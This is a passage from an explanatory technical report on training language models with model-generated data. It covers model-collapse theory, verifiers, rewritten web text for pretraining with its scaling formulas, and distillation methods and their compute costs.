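In the simplest version of their argument, a model estimates a single unknown number by averaging T noisy measurements. The first estimate is off by a random error e₁, with variance v. The model then produces T synthetic measurements scattered around its estimate, and their average differs from that estimate by a new error e₂, also with variance v. Under replacement, this average becomes the next estimate. After n rounds, the total error is e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ, with variance nv.

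If the data accumulate, the newest batch is one of n equal batches, so it shifts the estimate by eₙ/n. The total error is e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + …, with variance v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …). The sum in brackets converges to π²/6, so the variance never exceeds about 1.64v, however many rounds follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same bound for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of several inputs. They also considered an intermediate case, in which new synthetic data replace all earlier data but the dataset grows by T each round. In that case the error grows without limit, but only logarithmically.

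| Training data in each round | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic data, fixed amount | 10 | 100 | None |
| Newest synthetic data, growing amount | 2.93 | 5.19 | None |
| Real data and all synthetic data so far | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

The table shows squared error relative to a model trained only on the real data, which scores 1. Accumulation is much safer than replacement, but in this setting the synthetic data add noise and no information, so training on the real data alone works best. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, found the same bound for a large family of standard statistical models, not only for linear regression.

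Small language models behaved much as the theory predicts. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 million to 125 million weights on children's stories. Test error rose when each model's output replaced the earlier training data, but held steady or fell when the output was added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tested the value of keeping the original data rather than the value of human writing. In a model that generates faces, error rose slowly even when the earlier data was kept.

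Keeping the original data doesn't guarantee that every kind of model will avoid collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs, for any sample size n, a family of distributions in which a model fitted to n real samples is very accurate, but the next fit, after just n synthetic samples are added, has a fixed chance of collapsing. The family is artificial, but it rules out a theorem that covers every kind of model.

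Results on how much real data is enough seem to conflict. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that, for a Gaussian, any constant share of real data above zero prevents collapse, as does a share that shrinks towards zero slowly enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from a geometric analysis that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

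Part of the conflict is over the definition of model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers mean that the error grows without limit, and others mean any increase in error over training on real data alone. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. The Gaussian result concerns whether the estimates eventually reach the truth, however slowly. When the share of real data is small, the estimate of the mean converges more slowly, so a developer with a limited budget may still want much more real data than the theorem requires.

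### How much checking is enough

With a verifier, synthetic data that would otherwise add noise can improve a model. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are correct, and that a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 79% of the answers it accepts are correct (27 of every 34). Any verifier that accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones raises the share of correct answers. If the next model also answered correctly 79% of the time, and the verifier's mistakes were independent between rounds, a second round would raise the share to 97%.

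Real verifiers make the same mistakes repeatedly. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier with its own, possibly mistaken, estimate of the truth. The verifier rejects synthetic examples that are too far from what its estimate predicts and gives no other feedback. In linear regression, one round of this can improve the model, because filtering can remove more random error than the verifier's bias adds. Over many rounds, given enough accepted data, the model converges to the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the endpoint. If the verifier is slightly wrong, performance may therefore rise at first and later decline.

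The same paper describes a generator of handwritten digits that was trained on only 500 real images, then retrained 40 times on the 10% of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. On a measure of image quality where lower is better, the generator reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for one trained on 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, it deteriorated badly. But the strongest verifier was trained on the same 60,000 images, so it passed on information from real images that the generator was never trained on. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

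*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a linear model that adds random variation of size s to its answers, and a verifier that has the true answers and accepts only those with an error below a threshold δ. When s is larger than the model's original error and δ is well below s, retraining all the weights on the accepted answers shrinks the inherited part of the squared error roughly in proportion to (δ/s)⁴. Halving the threshold therefore cuts that part to about a sixteenth, but only if enough answers still pass, so even a verifier that has the true answers can be too strict. Repeating the process reduces the inherited part by a similar factor each round.

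When retraining changes only some of the weights, tightening the verifier's threshold helps at first and then hurts, because fewer answers pass and errors in the fixed weights affect which ones do. If the model's answers hardly vary, the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the model already handles well, so there is little to learn from them. Some randomness gives the verifier better answers to choose from, but too much makes the accepted data noisy or scarce. In theory, then, the best threshold varies from case to case, because it has to balance the accuracy, number and variety of the accepted examples.

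### Where real training departs from the theorems

The best-known collapse theorems assume that each generation trains only on plain samples from its predecessor. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this unrealistic because developers keep their old data. Training sets have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for its third. Developers can also give the generating model source documents to work from and filter what it writes. These practices make collapse less likely than the theorems suggest, but other practices make it more likely. For example, a developer may set a model to favour its most probable words. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this made the error rise faster when each generation's data replaced the previous generation's.

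Much of the theory also assumes that the model can represent the truth exactly and that training makes nearly the best possible use of the data, but neural networks meet neither condition. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), truncation error alone is enough to make the models drift away from the real distribution, even though each generation receives a fixed share of fresh real data. Yi and colleagues concede that for language there may be no single true model to converge to.

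The collapse theorems also measure success by closeness to the original distribution or to its true parameters. This suits a model meant to imitate human writing, but a developer who wants a successor to go beyond human text wants some departures from that distribution. A model that stops making common algebra mistakes has lost part of the original distribution and become more useful. But losing a rare, correct method of proof would make the model worse, and a proof checker couldn't prevent that loss once the model had stopped writing such proofs.

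## Experiments with training text written by models

A web page rewritten by a model draws on both the original page and the model, so theory does not determine how much a student model can gain from training on it. Experiments can measure the gain and help show how much comes from each source.

### How rewriting works

To make a rewrite, a developer gives a language model (the generator) a source document and a prompt, such as "Rewrite the document as a comprehensive FAQ". The developer repeats this for millions of documents, mixes the rewrites with natural text, and pretrains a new model on the mixture. One document can yield many different rewrites because the generator's output is partly random.

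A rewrite can contain things that the original page doesn't. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a page about the New Partnership for Africa's Development, which African leaders adopted in 2001. SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model, rewrote the page to say that five states had created the programme in 1999, a date that isn't on the page. A student model that learns this date is learning from SmolLM2, whether or not the date is right.

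In early experiments, models wrote whole texts without a source document. Datology AI, a data company, traces this approach from TinyStories, a set of children's stories for training very small models, to Microsoft's Phi models and the open dataset Cosmopedia. Models with under 2 billion weights could outperform much larger ones when trained on a mix of such text and ordinary text. But the generated text depended on the knowledge and habits of a large, expensive model such as GPT-4. In 2024, *Rephrasing the Web*, by Maini and colleagues, proposed having a smaller model restate existing pages instead, and the makers of the Nemotron-CC dataset later rephrased two trillion tokens this way.

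Later comparisons favour generating text from source text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a Meta study that trained more than 1,000 models, found that training on generated textbooks alone led to notably higher loss in many subjects than training on natural text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, a model trained on Cosmopedia averaged 10.33 on benchmarks, against 13.77 for one trained on DCLM, a strong collection of natural web text.

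### How large the generator has to be

The choice of prompt matters a lot. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* tested each prompt by training a model with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens. Natural pages rated highly for educational content gave an average score of 11.82. Replacing half of that text with Wikipedia-style paraphrases raised the score to 13.14, still below DCLM's. Replacing it with maths problems and worked solutions, made from the same kind of page, raised it to 15.31.

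Making the generator larger helped much less. These are the results for the maths prompt with five sizes of Google's Gemma 3:

| Generator's weights | Average score | School maths (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 10.60 | 44.42 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 12.36 | 53.81 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 13.51 | 46.03 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 13.96 | 43.39 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 14.30 | 42.08 |

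The pattern was similar for a student with 6.2 billion weights. Its average score rose from 14.39 with the smallest generator to 16.85 with the second smallest, then stayed between 16.69 and 17.06 with larger ones. Other teams found that the gains levelled off at somewhat larger generator sizes. Datology AI found that rewrites improved as the generator grew from 1 to 3 billion weights and that the gains began to level off at 8 billion. The Meta study found no reliable benefit beyond about 8 billion.

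On average, a generator with 27 billion weights didn't produce much better training text than one with 1 billion, which suggests that students didn't gain mainly by absorbing the generator's knowledge. School maths scores, however, rose with every increase in generator size, which suggests that larger generators did pass on some mathematical skill. The average doesn't show this gain because reading scores fell.

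A lack of variety may explain why a more capable model can write worse training text. In a sample of 1,000 maths rewrites from each of two models, all of the rewrites by Alibaba's Qwen 3 had a complete problem and solution, but only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites still scored higher, averaging 16.55 across four prompts against 14.49 for those trained on Qwen's. In a larger sample of 10,000, 7,619 of Qwen's rewrites began with the same word, whereas SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. This evidence is only suggestive because the two models differ in other ways, including SmolLM2's specific training on rewriting tasks.

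Rewriting text also takes much less computing with a small model. SmolLM2 wrote the 486 billion tokens of the FinePhrase dataset in about 14,700 hours of computing on a single high-end chip, while an earlier project needed about 352,000 hours to produce 400 billion tokens with a model of 70 billion weights.

Some of the benchmark gains probably reflect practice with the test format. SmolLM2's table prompt, which ends each rewrite with a question and answer, raised the SQuAD reading score by 18.7 points over DCLM. But the score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, fell from 9.25 to 7.66. Mixing in more natural text recovers some of this loss and improves overall results. With the tutorial prompt, a student trained only on rewrites scored 12.32 overall, and one trained on an even mixture of rewrites and natural text scored 14.30.

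### How much text to rewrite

In the Meta study, models trained on one third rewrites and two thirds natural text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone, at least with larger amounts of data. Models trained only on rewrites were no faster than those trained on natural text alone. The best share of rewrites settled near 30%. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* found the best benchmark scores at 60% to 80% rewrites, so the best share depends on what the developer measures.

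The Meta study treated rewrites as free. Roberts and colleagues counted their cost and derived a formula for the loss:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

L is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of a test text, so lower is better. N is the number of weights in the new model, D is the number of training tokens, R is the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and T is the number of natural tokens available. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results of many training runs. The first two terms shrink as the model and its training set grow.

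E(R) is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. It depends on how closely the training mixture resembles the test text. The measure of this is the KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. Roberts and colleagues approximate the floor as

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R).

Each λ stands for the part of the test text that one source, natural text or rewrites, covers better, and the matching ρ for how well the other source covers that part. As the share of rewrites grows, the λₙ term raises the floor because rewrites replace natural text, while the λₛ term lowers it because they add material that natural text lacks. With the fitted values, the floor falls from 0.806 with no rewrites to 0.730 at a 10% share and 0.723 at 33%, then rises to 0.790 with rewrites alone. By this estimate,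 a 10% share achieves about nine tenths of the possible reduction.

The last term is a penalty for reading the same natural text repeatedly:

F = P(1 − R)^s × ((1 − R)D/T − 1)

Here (1 − R)D/T is the number of passes through the natural text, and P and s are fitted constants. The penalty is zero until the first pass is complete.

The cost formula is simpler:

C = 6ND + 4·Nᵣ·R·D

C is the number of FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), and Nᵣ is the number of weights in the rewriter. For each training token, the new model uses about 2 FLOPs per weight to make its prediction and 4 to work out the corrections. For each rewritten token, the rewriter uses 2 FLOPs per weight to read the source and 2 to write the new version. Rewriting therefore increases training compute by a fraction of (2/3) × R × Nᵣ/N, where R is the rewritten share of the training tokens and N is the number of weights in the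 new model. If R is 32% and the rewriter has 1.7 billion weights, the increase is about 36% for a model with 1 billion weights and under 2% for one with 22 billion.

This is why larger projects can do more rewriting. On Paloma, a test set drawn from 16 sources of text, the estimated best share rises from under 10% at a budget of 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 32% at 10²². The formula leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter, SmolLM2, which took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, some eleven times as much as the largest run that used its rewrites. As with ImageNet, a developer can ignore that compute only if the earlier model would exist anyway.

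### Students that outscore their rewriter

Roberts and colleagues first considered a developer with plenty of natural text and a limited computing budget. The natural text was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and SmolLM2 generated the rewrites. After fitting the formula to small runs, the team trained four models with 22 billion weights on 76 billion tokens each, changing only the share of rewrites. The predicted best share, 32%, gave the lowest loss on Paloma, and that loss was within 1.1% of the forecast.

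| Model | Paloma loss | Maths loss | Code loss | Question-answering loss | Question-answering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrites | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 0.731 | 61.9% |
| 32% rewrites | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 0.700 | 62.2% |
| 50% rewrites | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 0.698 | 62.0% |
| Rewrites only | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 0.719 | 59.4% |
| SmolLM2, the rewriter | 0.972 | 0.697 | 0.426 | 0.709 | 60.6% |

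The model trained on 32% rewrites had a lower loss than SmolLM2 on 10 of Paloma's 16 sources, although SmolLM2 was slightly better on average, at 0.972 bits per byte against 0.983. A model can therefore reach a lower loss on some sources than the model that rewrote its training text.

The comparison is weaker evidence of what the rewrites contributed. The student has 13 times as many weights as SmolLM2, and the model of the student's size trained without rewrites already beat SmolLM2 on six sources. The version of SmolLM2 in the comparison had also been trained further to follow instructions, which made it worse at predicting ordinary text. The student won on only three sources when compared with the version from before that training.

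Maths and code provide the clearest evidence of inherited ability. Switching from natural text alone to rewrites alone cut the maths loss from 1.33 to 0.80 and the code loss from 1.04 to 0.53. SmolLM2 had trained on special collections of maths and code, and FineWeb-Edu contains little of either. The students apparently learned some of this material through the rewrites, though SmolLM2 stayed well ahead of them on both. The effect also appears in the Paloma results, where one source, programming languages, accounts for about a third of the average improvement from 32% rewrites, while the loss on Wikipedia fell only from 0.726 to 0.716.

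A developer with better natural text would gain less from adding model-written text. When Roberts and colleagues repeated the test with small models on DCLM, the best share of model-written text was about 8%, and it lowered the floor by only 0.006 bits per byte, compared with 0.083 on FineWeb-Edu. Much of the gain on FineWeb-Edu probably came from filling gaps that other natural text could also have filled.

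On FineWeb-Edu, at least, rewrites reduce the amount of training text needed to reach a given loss. According to the fitted formula, a model trained on natural text alone with 10²² FLOPs would need about five times as much text to match the best mixture. A second fit, which included more runs, gives twelve times. Both fits also imply that eventually no amount of natural text from FineWeb-Edu could match the mixture, but only at 2 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, far beyond any run in the study. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that rewrites reduce the text needed than that they are required.

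### A rewriter trained on the same text

A leading laboratory may have no stronger model to use and no more good text to collect. To simulate this, Roberts and colleagues limited the natural text to 5 billion tokens and trained their own rewriters on it. Each rewriter had as many weights as the model it was meant to help, from 550 million to 3 billion. They trained it on one pass through the natural text, taught it to follow the prompts, and had it rewrite the text many times. They then trained the new model on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites.

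At every model size, the best mixture of natural text and rewrites beat the best run on natural text alone. For the model with 3 billion weights, the best share of rewrites grew from 13% when the computing budget allowed 3 passes through the natural text to 71% when it allowed 24. After 24 passes through natural text alone, the loss was 1.512, because the model had begun to memorise its training text and had become worse at predicting other text. The lowest loss among the versions saved during that run was 1.241. With 71% rewrites and the same budget, the final loss was about 1.165.

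The fitted formula suggests that the rewrites help mainly because they replace repeated pages with new wordings of the same content. For the same model, 24 passes through natural text carry a repetition penalty of 0.40 bits per byte. With 71% rewrites, the budget covers fewer than 5 passes, and the penalty falls to about 0.005. The floor is slightly worse with that many rewrites, at 1.13 against 1.08. Some of the fitted constants are uncertain, but the difference in the penalty is large enough to suggest this explanation.

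Roberts and colleagues also tested how much a student with 1 billion weights gains from the rewrites of a model with 3 billion weights trained on the same text. When the student trained only on rewrites, at a budget of 12 passes, it closed 52% of the gap between a model of its own size and one with 3 billion weights. With the best mixtures of rewrites and original text, it closed between −4% and 22%. A student trained on little except rewrites can therefore gain a good deal of the larger model's advantage, but one also trained on the originals gains much less.

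These experiments still made some use of outside language models. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, wrote the 4,000 examples that taught each rewriter to follow the prompts. The examples came to 7 million tokens, about 0.1% as much as the natural text, so they could have conveyed little general knowledge, and people could have written them instead. Two outside models also judged the rewriters' work, which helped the team choose which version of each rewriter to use. Even the natural text depended indirectly on a language model, because the classifier that selects FineWeb-Edu's pages relies on ratings from Meta's Llama 3.

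### Getting more from the same pages

The arrangement of rewrites matters too. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens of web text. Llama 3.1 8B, an outside model, rewrote each page up to 32 times. Mixing in these rewrites reduced the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, about as much as 1.48 times as many natural tokens would have.

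The researchers then joined all the rewrites of a page end to end, with the original last, to form one long "megadoc". The student trained on the same text in a different order, but the gain rose to the equivalent of 1.64 times as many natural tokens. This extra gain can't have come from the generator's knowledge, because the generator wrote nothing new. Part of the reason seems to be that a student can train on megadocs for much longer before it starts to memorise them. In another version, the researchers divided each page into sections and had the generator insert the background knowledge and reasoning that led from one to the next. The gain was then 1.80 times, but some of that may be inherited from the generator, which was adding explanations of its own.

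Llama was far more capable than these students, so some of the basic gain from rewriting could also be inherited from it. But one result suggests that inheritance doesn't explain all of the gain. Rewrites from the same generator reduced loss more in a student five times as large than in the smaller students, even though the larger student was closer to the generator in ability.

Better evidence comes from an earlier experiment by Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto, which tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about a small set of articles containing 1.3 million tokens. Further training on the articles themselves improved the model's accuracy by at most 3.5%. Training on 840 million tokens of its own rewrites, with no stronger model involved, improved it by 16.6%. Rewrites by a version with 1 billion weights were of little use, and those by a version with 70 billion were not much better than the model's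 own. Apparently, the model doing the rewriting has to be good enough to restate a text properly, but ability beyond that adds little.

That experiment measured how well a model learns facts stated in the articles, so it is weak evidence about abilities the articles don't teach.

### Why lower loss may not mean new abilities

Most of the evidence from Roberts and colleagues consists of losses. To measure the maths loss, they calculated how many bits the model needed to encode each problem's reference solution. For a 100-byte solution, a drop from 1.33 to 0.80 bits per byte means 80 bits instead of 133. That makes the exact wording 2⁵³ times as likely, but its probability is still 1 in 2⁸⁰. The loss doesn't measure whether the model can write a different correct solution. The code loss has the same weakness, because it measures how well a model predicts a reference program rather than whether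 the programs it writes work.

Accuracy changed much less than loss where accuracy figures are available. With 32% rewrites, the question-answering loss fell from 0.731 to 0.700, but accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 62.2%. With 50% rewrites, the loss on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 0.850 to 0.809, but accuracy also fell, from 44.9% to 44.4%.

The maths results also vary with the kind of problem. With 50% rewrites, the loss on school word problems fell from 0.825 to 0.450. On Minerva MATH, a set of harder problems in subjects such as geometry and precalculus, it fell from 1.191 to 0.541, so the improvement extended beyond the basic arithmetic specified in the maths prompt. But the loss on TheoremQA, whose problems require theorems, rose from 2.79 to 3.14. Losses alone can't show whether the student got better at solving these problems or only became familiar with how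 written solutions look.

Adding more specialised maths data may help only up to a point. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) drew its synthetic training text from web pages about maths. Roberts and colleagues report that a model with 123 billion weights wrote this text to train models with 1 to 8 billion, and that the gains from training on it levelled off near 300 billion tokens.

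Accuracy results for larger students are more encouraging. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), students trained on Datology AI's dataset scored higher than those trained on the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC, by 3.1, 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points at 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, averaged over 14 tasks. This shows that a better recipe for synthetic text keeps its advantage as students grow, but it doesn't measure how much synthetic text adds to natural text, because both datasets are synthetic.

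A more direct test of new abilities would look for problems that a student can solve but that its rewriter and an equally large model trained on natural text both fail to solve, even after many attempts. The averages that Roberts and colleagues compared can't reveal such problems.

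## Experiments in which one model teaches another

A student model trained on rewrites learns only from the words the generator wrote. In distillation, the student can also learn from the probabilities its teacher assigned to all the other possible words, and in some forms of distillation the teacher corrects text the student wrote.

### Three ways to learn from a teacher

Suppose a text begins "She poured the tea into a" and only three tokens can follow. The teacher gives "cup" a probability of 70%, "mug" 28% and "shoe" 2%. If the teacher writes "cup", a student that trains on this one answer treats "mug" and "shoe" as equally wrong. A student that trains on the probabilities can also learn that "mug" was a sensible choice and "shoe" was not.

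This changes what the student learns from a single token. A language model computes a score for each possible token and turns the scores into probabilities. Training moves each score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current one. If the student initially gives each of the three words a probability of one third, training on the written answer "cup" raises the score for "cup" by 0.67 and lowers the other two by 0.33 each. Training on the teacher's probabilities raises "cup" by 0.37, lowers "shoe" by 0.31, and lowers "mug" by only 0.05.

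To match the probabilities, a developer runs both models over the same text and, at every token, minimises the KL divergence

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log₂(q(v)/p(v)),

where q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Developers often mix this with the ordinary next-token loss. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, write the mixture as (1 − α) × text loss + α × teacher loss, so α = 0 is ordinary pretraining and α = 1 ignores which token really came next.

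Training on the teacher's written answers uses only the ordinary loss, −log₂ p(v) for each token the teacher wrote. Over many samples this leads to the same target, because the teacher writes "cup" 70% of the time. But "shoe" appears only once in 50 samples on average, so the student needs far more text to learn how unlikely it is. This method doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities, and it works even if the two models divide text into tokens differently.

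Neither method lets the student practise recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation does, because the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Its usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two models:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log₂(p(v)/q(v)).

*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, estimates how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's, using the tokens that the student wrote. The reward for each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student wrote "shoe" after giving it a 30% chance, and the teacher gave it a 2% chance, the reward is log₂(0.02/0.30), or −3.9 bits.

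The direction of the divergence matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly:

| Model | "cup" | "mug" | "shoe" | Forward KL, KL(q‖p) | Reverse KL, KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 70% | 28% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Student that almost always writes "cup" | 97% | 1% | 2% | 1.02 bits | 0.41 bits |
| Student that writes "shoe" too often | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.40 bits | 0.83 bits |

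Forward KL penalises a student for neglecting something the teacher might write, so it gives a lower penalty to the student that writes "shoe" too often. The student that almost never writes "mug" gets a lower penalty under reverse KL, which penalises writing something the teacher wouldn't. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) uses the standard names for these tendencies, mode-covering for forward KL and mode-seeking for reverse KL.

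In Thinking Machines Lab's example of this scoring, the student is asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan and treats the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher gives the heaviest penalties to tokens that begin the mistaken phrases. It does not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer follows naturally from everything before it.

A teacher model may give weaker guidance on long problems, where it may have to score the continuation of an argument that went wrong much earlier. In *Knowing When to Teach* (2026), a teacher had to finish answers that a student had begun. The longer the student's part was, the less often the teacher recovered the correct answer. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) also reports that the teacher's guidance gets worse further into the student's text.

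### Distillation against reinforcement learning

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same starting model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. One copy trained on 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. The other had no teacher and went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, programming and science. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives these scores:

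| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Mixed maths problems (MATH-500) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model won every time, but its teacher's ability had come from reinforcement learning. R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, started as a pretrained model with 671 billion weights and was trained on problems with checkable answers, without example solutions. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Distillation passed on to a small model what a large one had learned through reinforcement learning, and the comparison leaves out the compute that this learning took. DeepSeek's researchers thought that going beyond human intelligence might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

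Small models could also make some progress without a reasoning model to copy. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI released the first reasoning model and so can't have learned from the output of one. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version.

On-policy distillation saves even more compute. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, who started with a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% in 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800.

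The lab then ran a similar experiment. Its student had 8 billion weights and scored 60% after training on 400,000 written answers. On-policy distillation took it to 70% in about 150 steps, using 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for the student and teacher together. By extrapolation, reaching 70% with written answers alone would have taken about 2 million of them. Training on the extra answers would have cost 9 times as much as on-policy distillation, or about 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them first. (The lab counted the cost of a teacher with 32 billion weights, though it actually used one with 8 billion, which taught slightly better.)

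Another of its experiments separates finding a skill from copying it. The lab trained an 8-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained version to teach the original model. The student reached the teacher's level in under 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation. It could learn nearly all of the skill from repeated attempts at a single maths problem. As with imitation in general, the student gets feedback on every token instead of once per attempt.

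However, the 50-fold saving is possible only after someone has trained the teacher with reinforcement learning. The saving is strong evidence that a teacher reduces the resources needed to train another model in a skill that models already have, but it isn't evidence that a teacher helps with a skill no model has yet.

The method also needs a student that sometimes writes suitable answers, since the teacher can score only what the student produces. Thinking Machines Lab therefore normally trains the student on written text first. In one case, the lab trained a finished chat model on a mixture of company documents and chat data. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then used an earlier version of the model as the teacher, which brought the instruction-following score back to 83% and raised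 the document score to 41%. A system that keeps learning after release might preserve its older skills this way.

### When the teacher has to be paid for

Whether distillation beats ordinary training depends heavily on whose budget the teacher comes out of. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. The resulting formula for a student's loss on real text is

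L_S = L_T + G × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of weights in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the remaining letters except G are fitted constants. (This α is an exponent, not the mixing weight above.) As N and D grow, the last term shrinks and the student approaches its teacher's loss.

G describes how hard this particular teacher is to imitate:

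G = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d × L₀))^(1/f))^(−c × f)

Here L₀ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training, and c₀, c, d and f are additional fitted constants. A better teacher has a lower L_T but a higher G. Past a certain point, the rise in G outweighs the fall in L_T, and a better teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. The teacher's size and training data affected the student's loss only through L_T.

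With all its constants positive, this formula always predicts that the student will perform slightly worse than its teacher. Some students in the study beat their teachers, so the formula can't be exact for those students, even though its typical error is only about 1%.

Ordinary training doesn't depend on a teacher, and with enough data or computation it always matched or outperformed distillation. Larger students needed more data or computation before this happened. With less, distillation was better if the teacher already existed or had other uses. If a developer had to train a teacher for only one student, it was always better to spend the whole budget on the student.

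Training a student model with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Running a teacher with 7 billion weights over the same text adds about 1.4 × 10²¹, and training that teacher on 140 billion tokens adds about 5.9 × 10²¹. The total is about 13 times the compute needed to train the student alone. A developer who can use an existing language model as the teacher avoids the largest part of that total, which is training the teacher.

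### Students that surpass their teachers

Most distillation moves skill from a large model to a small one, whereas a successor is supposed to be better than what came before. Lu and Liu tested this more relevant case. They trained 24 teachers, from 0.7 to 8 billion weights and on 10 to 300 billion tokens, and used each to help pretrain a student with 1.7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens. For each teacher they report the best of six values of α. The changes below are relative to the same student without a teacher:

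| Teacher's weights | Teacher's tokens | Error on similar text | Error on other text | Accuracy on 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 30 billion | 1.2% worse | 0.5% worse | 1.3% better |
| 1.7 billion | 50 billion | 1.0% better | 3.5% better | 1.5% better |
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | 3.3% better | 7.6% better | 4.3% better |
| 8 billion | 30 billion | 3.2% better | 5.4% better | 4.3% better |
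| 8 billion | 300 billion | 4.0% better | 7.2% better | 2.8% better |

A teacher no better than the student still helped, as long as the student also learned from the real text. The strongest teacher did not produce the most accurate student. Lu and Liu conclude that a teacher's loss predicts the student's error on similar text but is a poor predictor of the student's other abilities. The formula from Busbridge and colleagues predicts only loss on one kind of text.

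The gains are modest compared with the effect of more data. Lu and Liu found that an identical model without a teacher improved by roughly 6%, 8% and 4% on the three measures when it trained on 80 billion tokens instead of 50 billion, which is about as much as the best teachers achieved. Weaker teachers also helped larger students less. When teacher and student each trained on 50 billion tokens, every smaller teacher made a student with 8 billion weights worse at predicting text similar to its training data. The student's test accuracy improved by at most 1.8%, which is less than one percentage point.

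*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, popularized the idea of a weak model supervising a strong one. A small model labels examples, a larger pretrained model trains on the labels, and the larger model can become more accurate than its supervisor. The labels show it which task to do, while much of its ability comes from its pretraining. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for some kinds of prediction and under certain assumptions, the student beats the teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. According to the same analysis, a student trained for too long starts to copy the teacher's mistakes.

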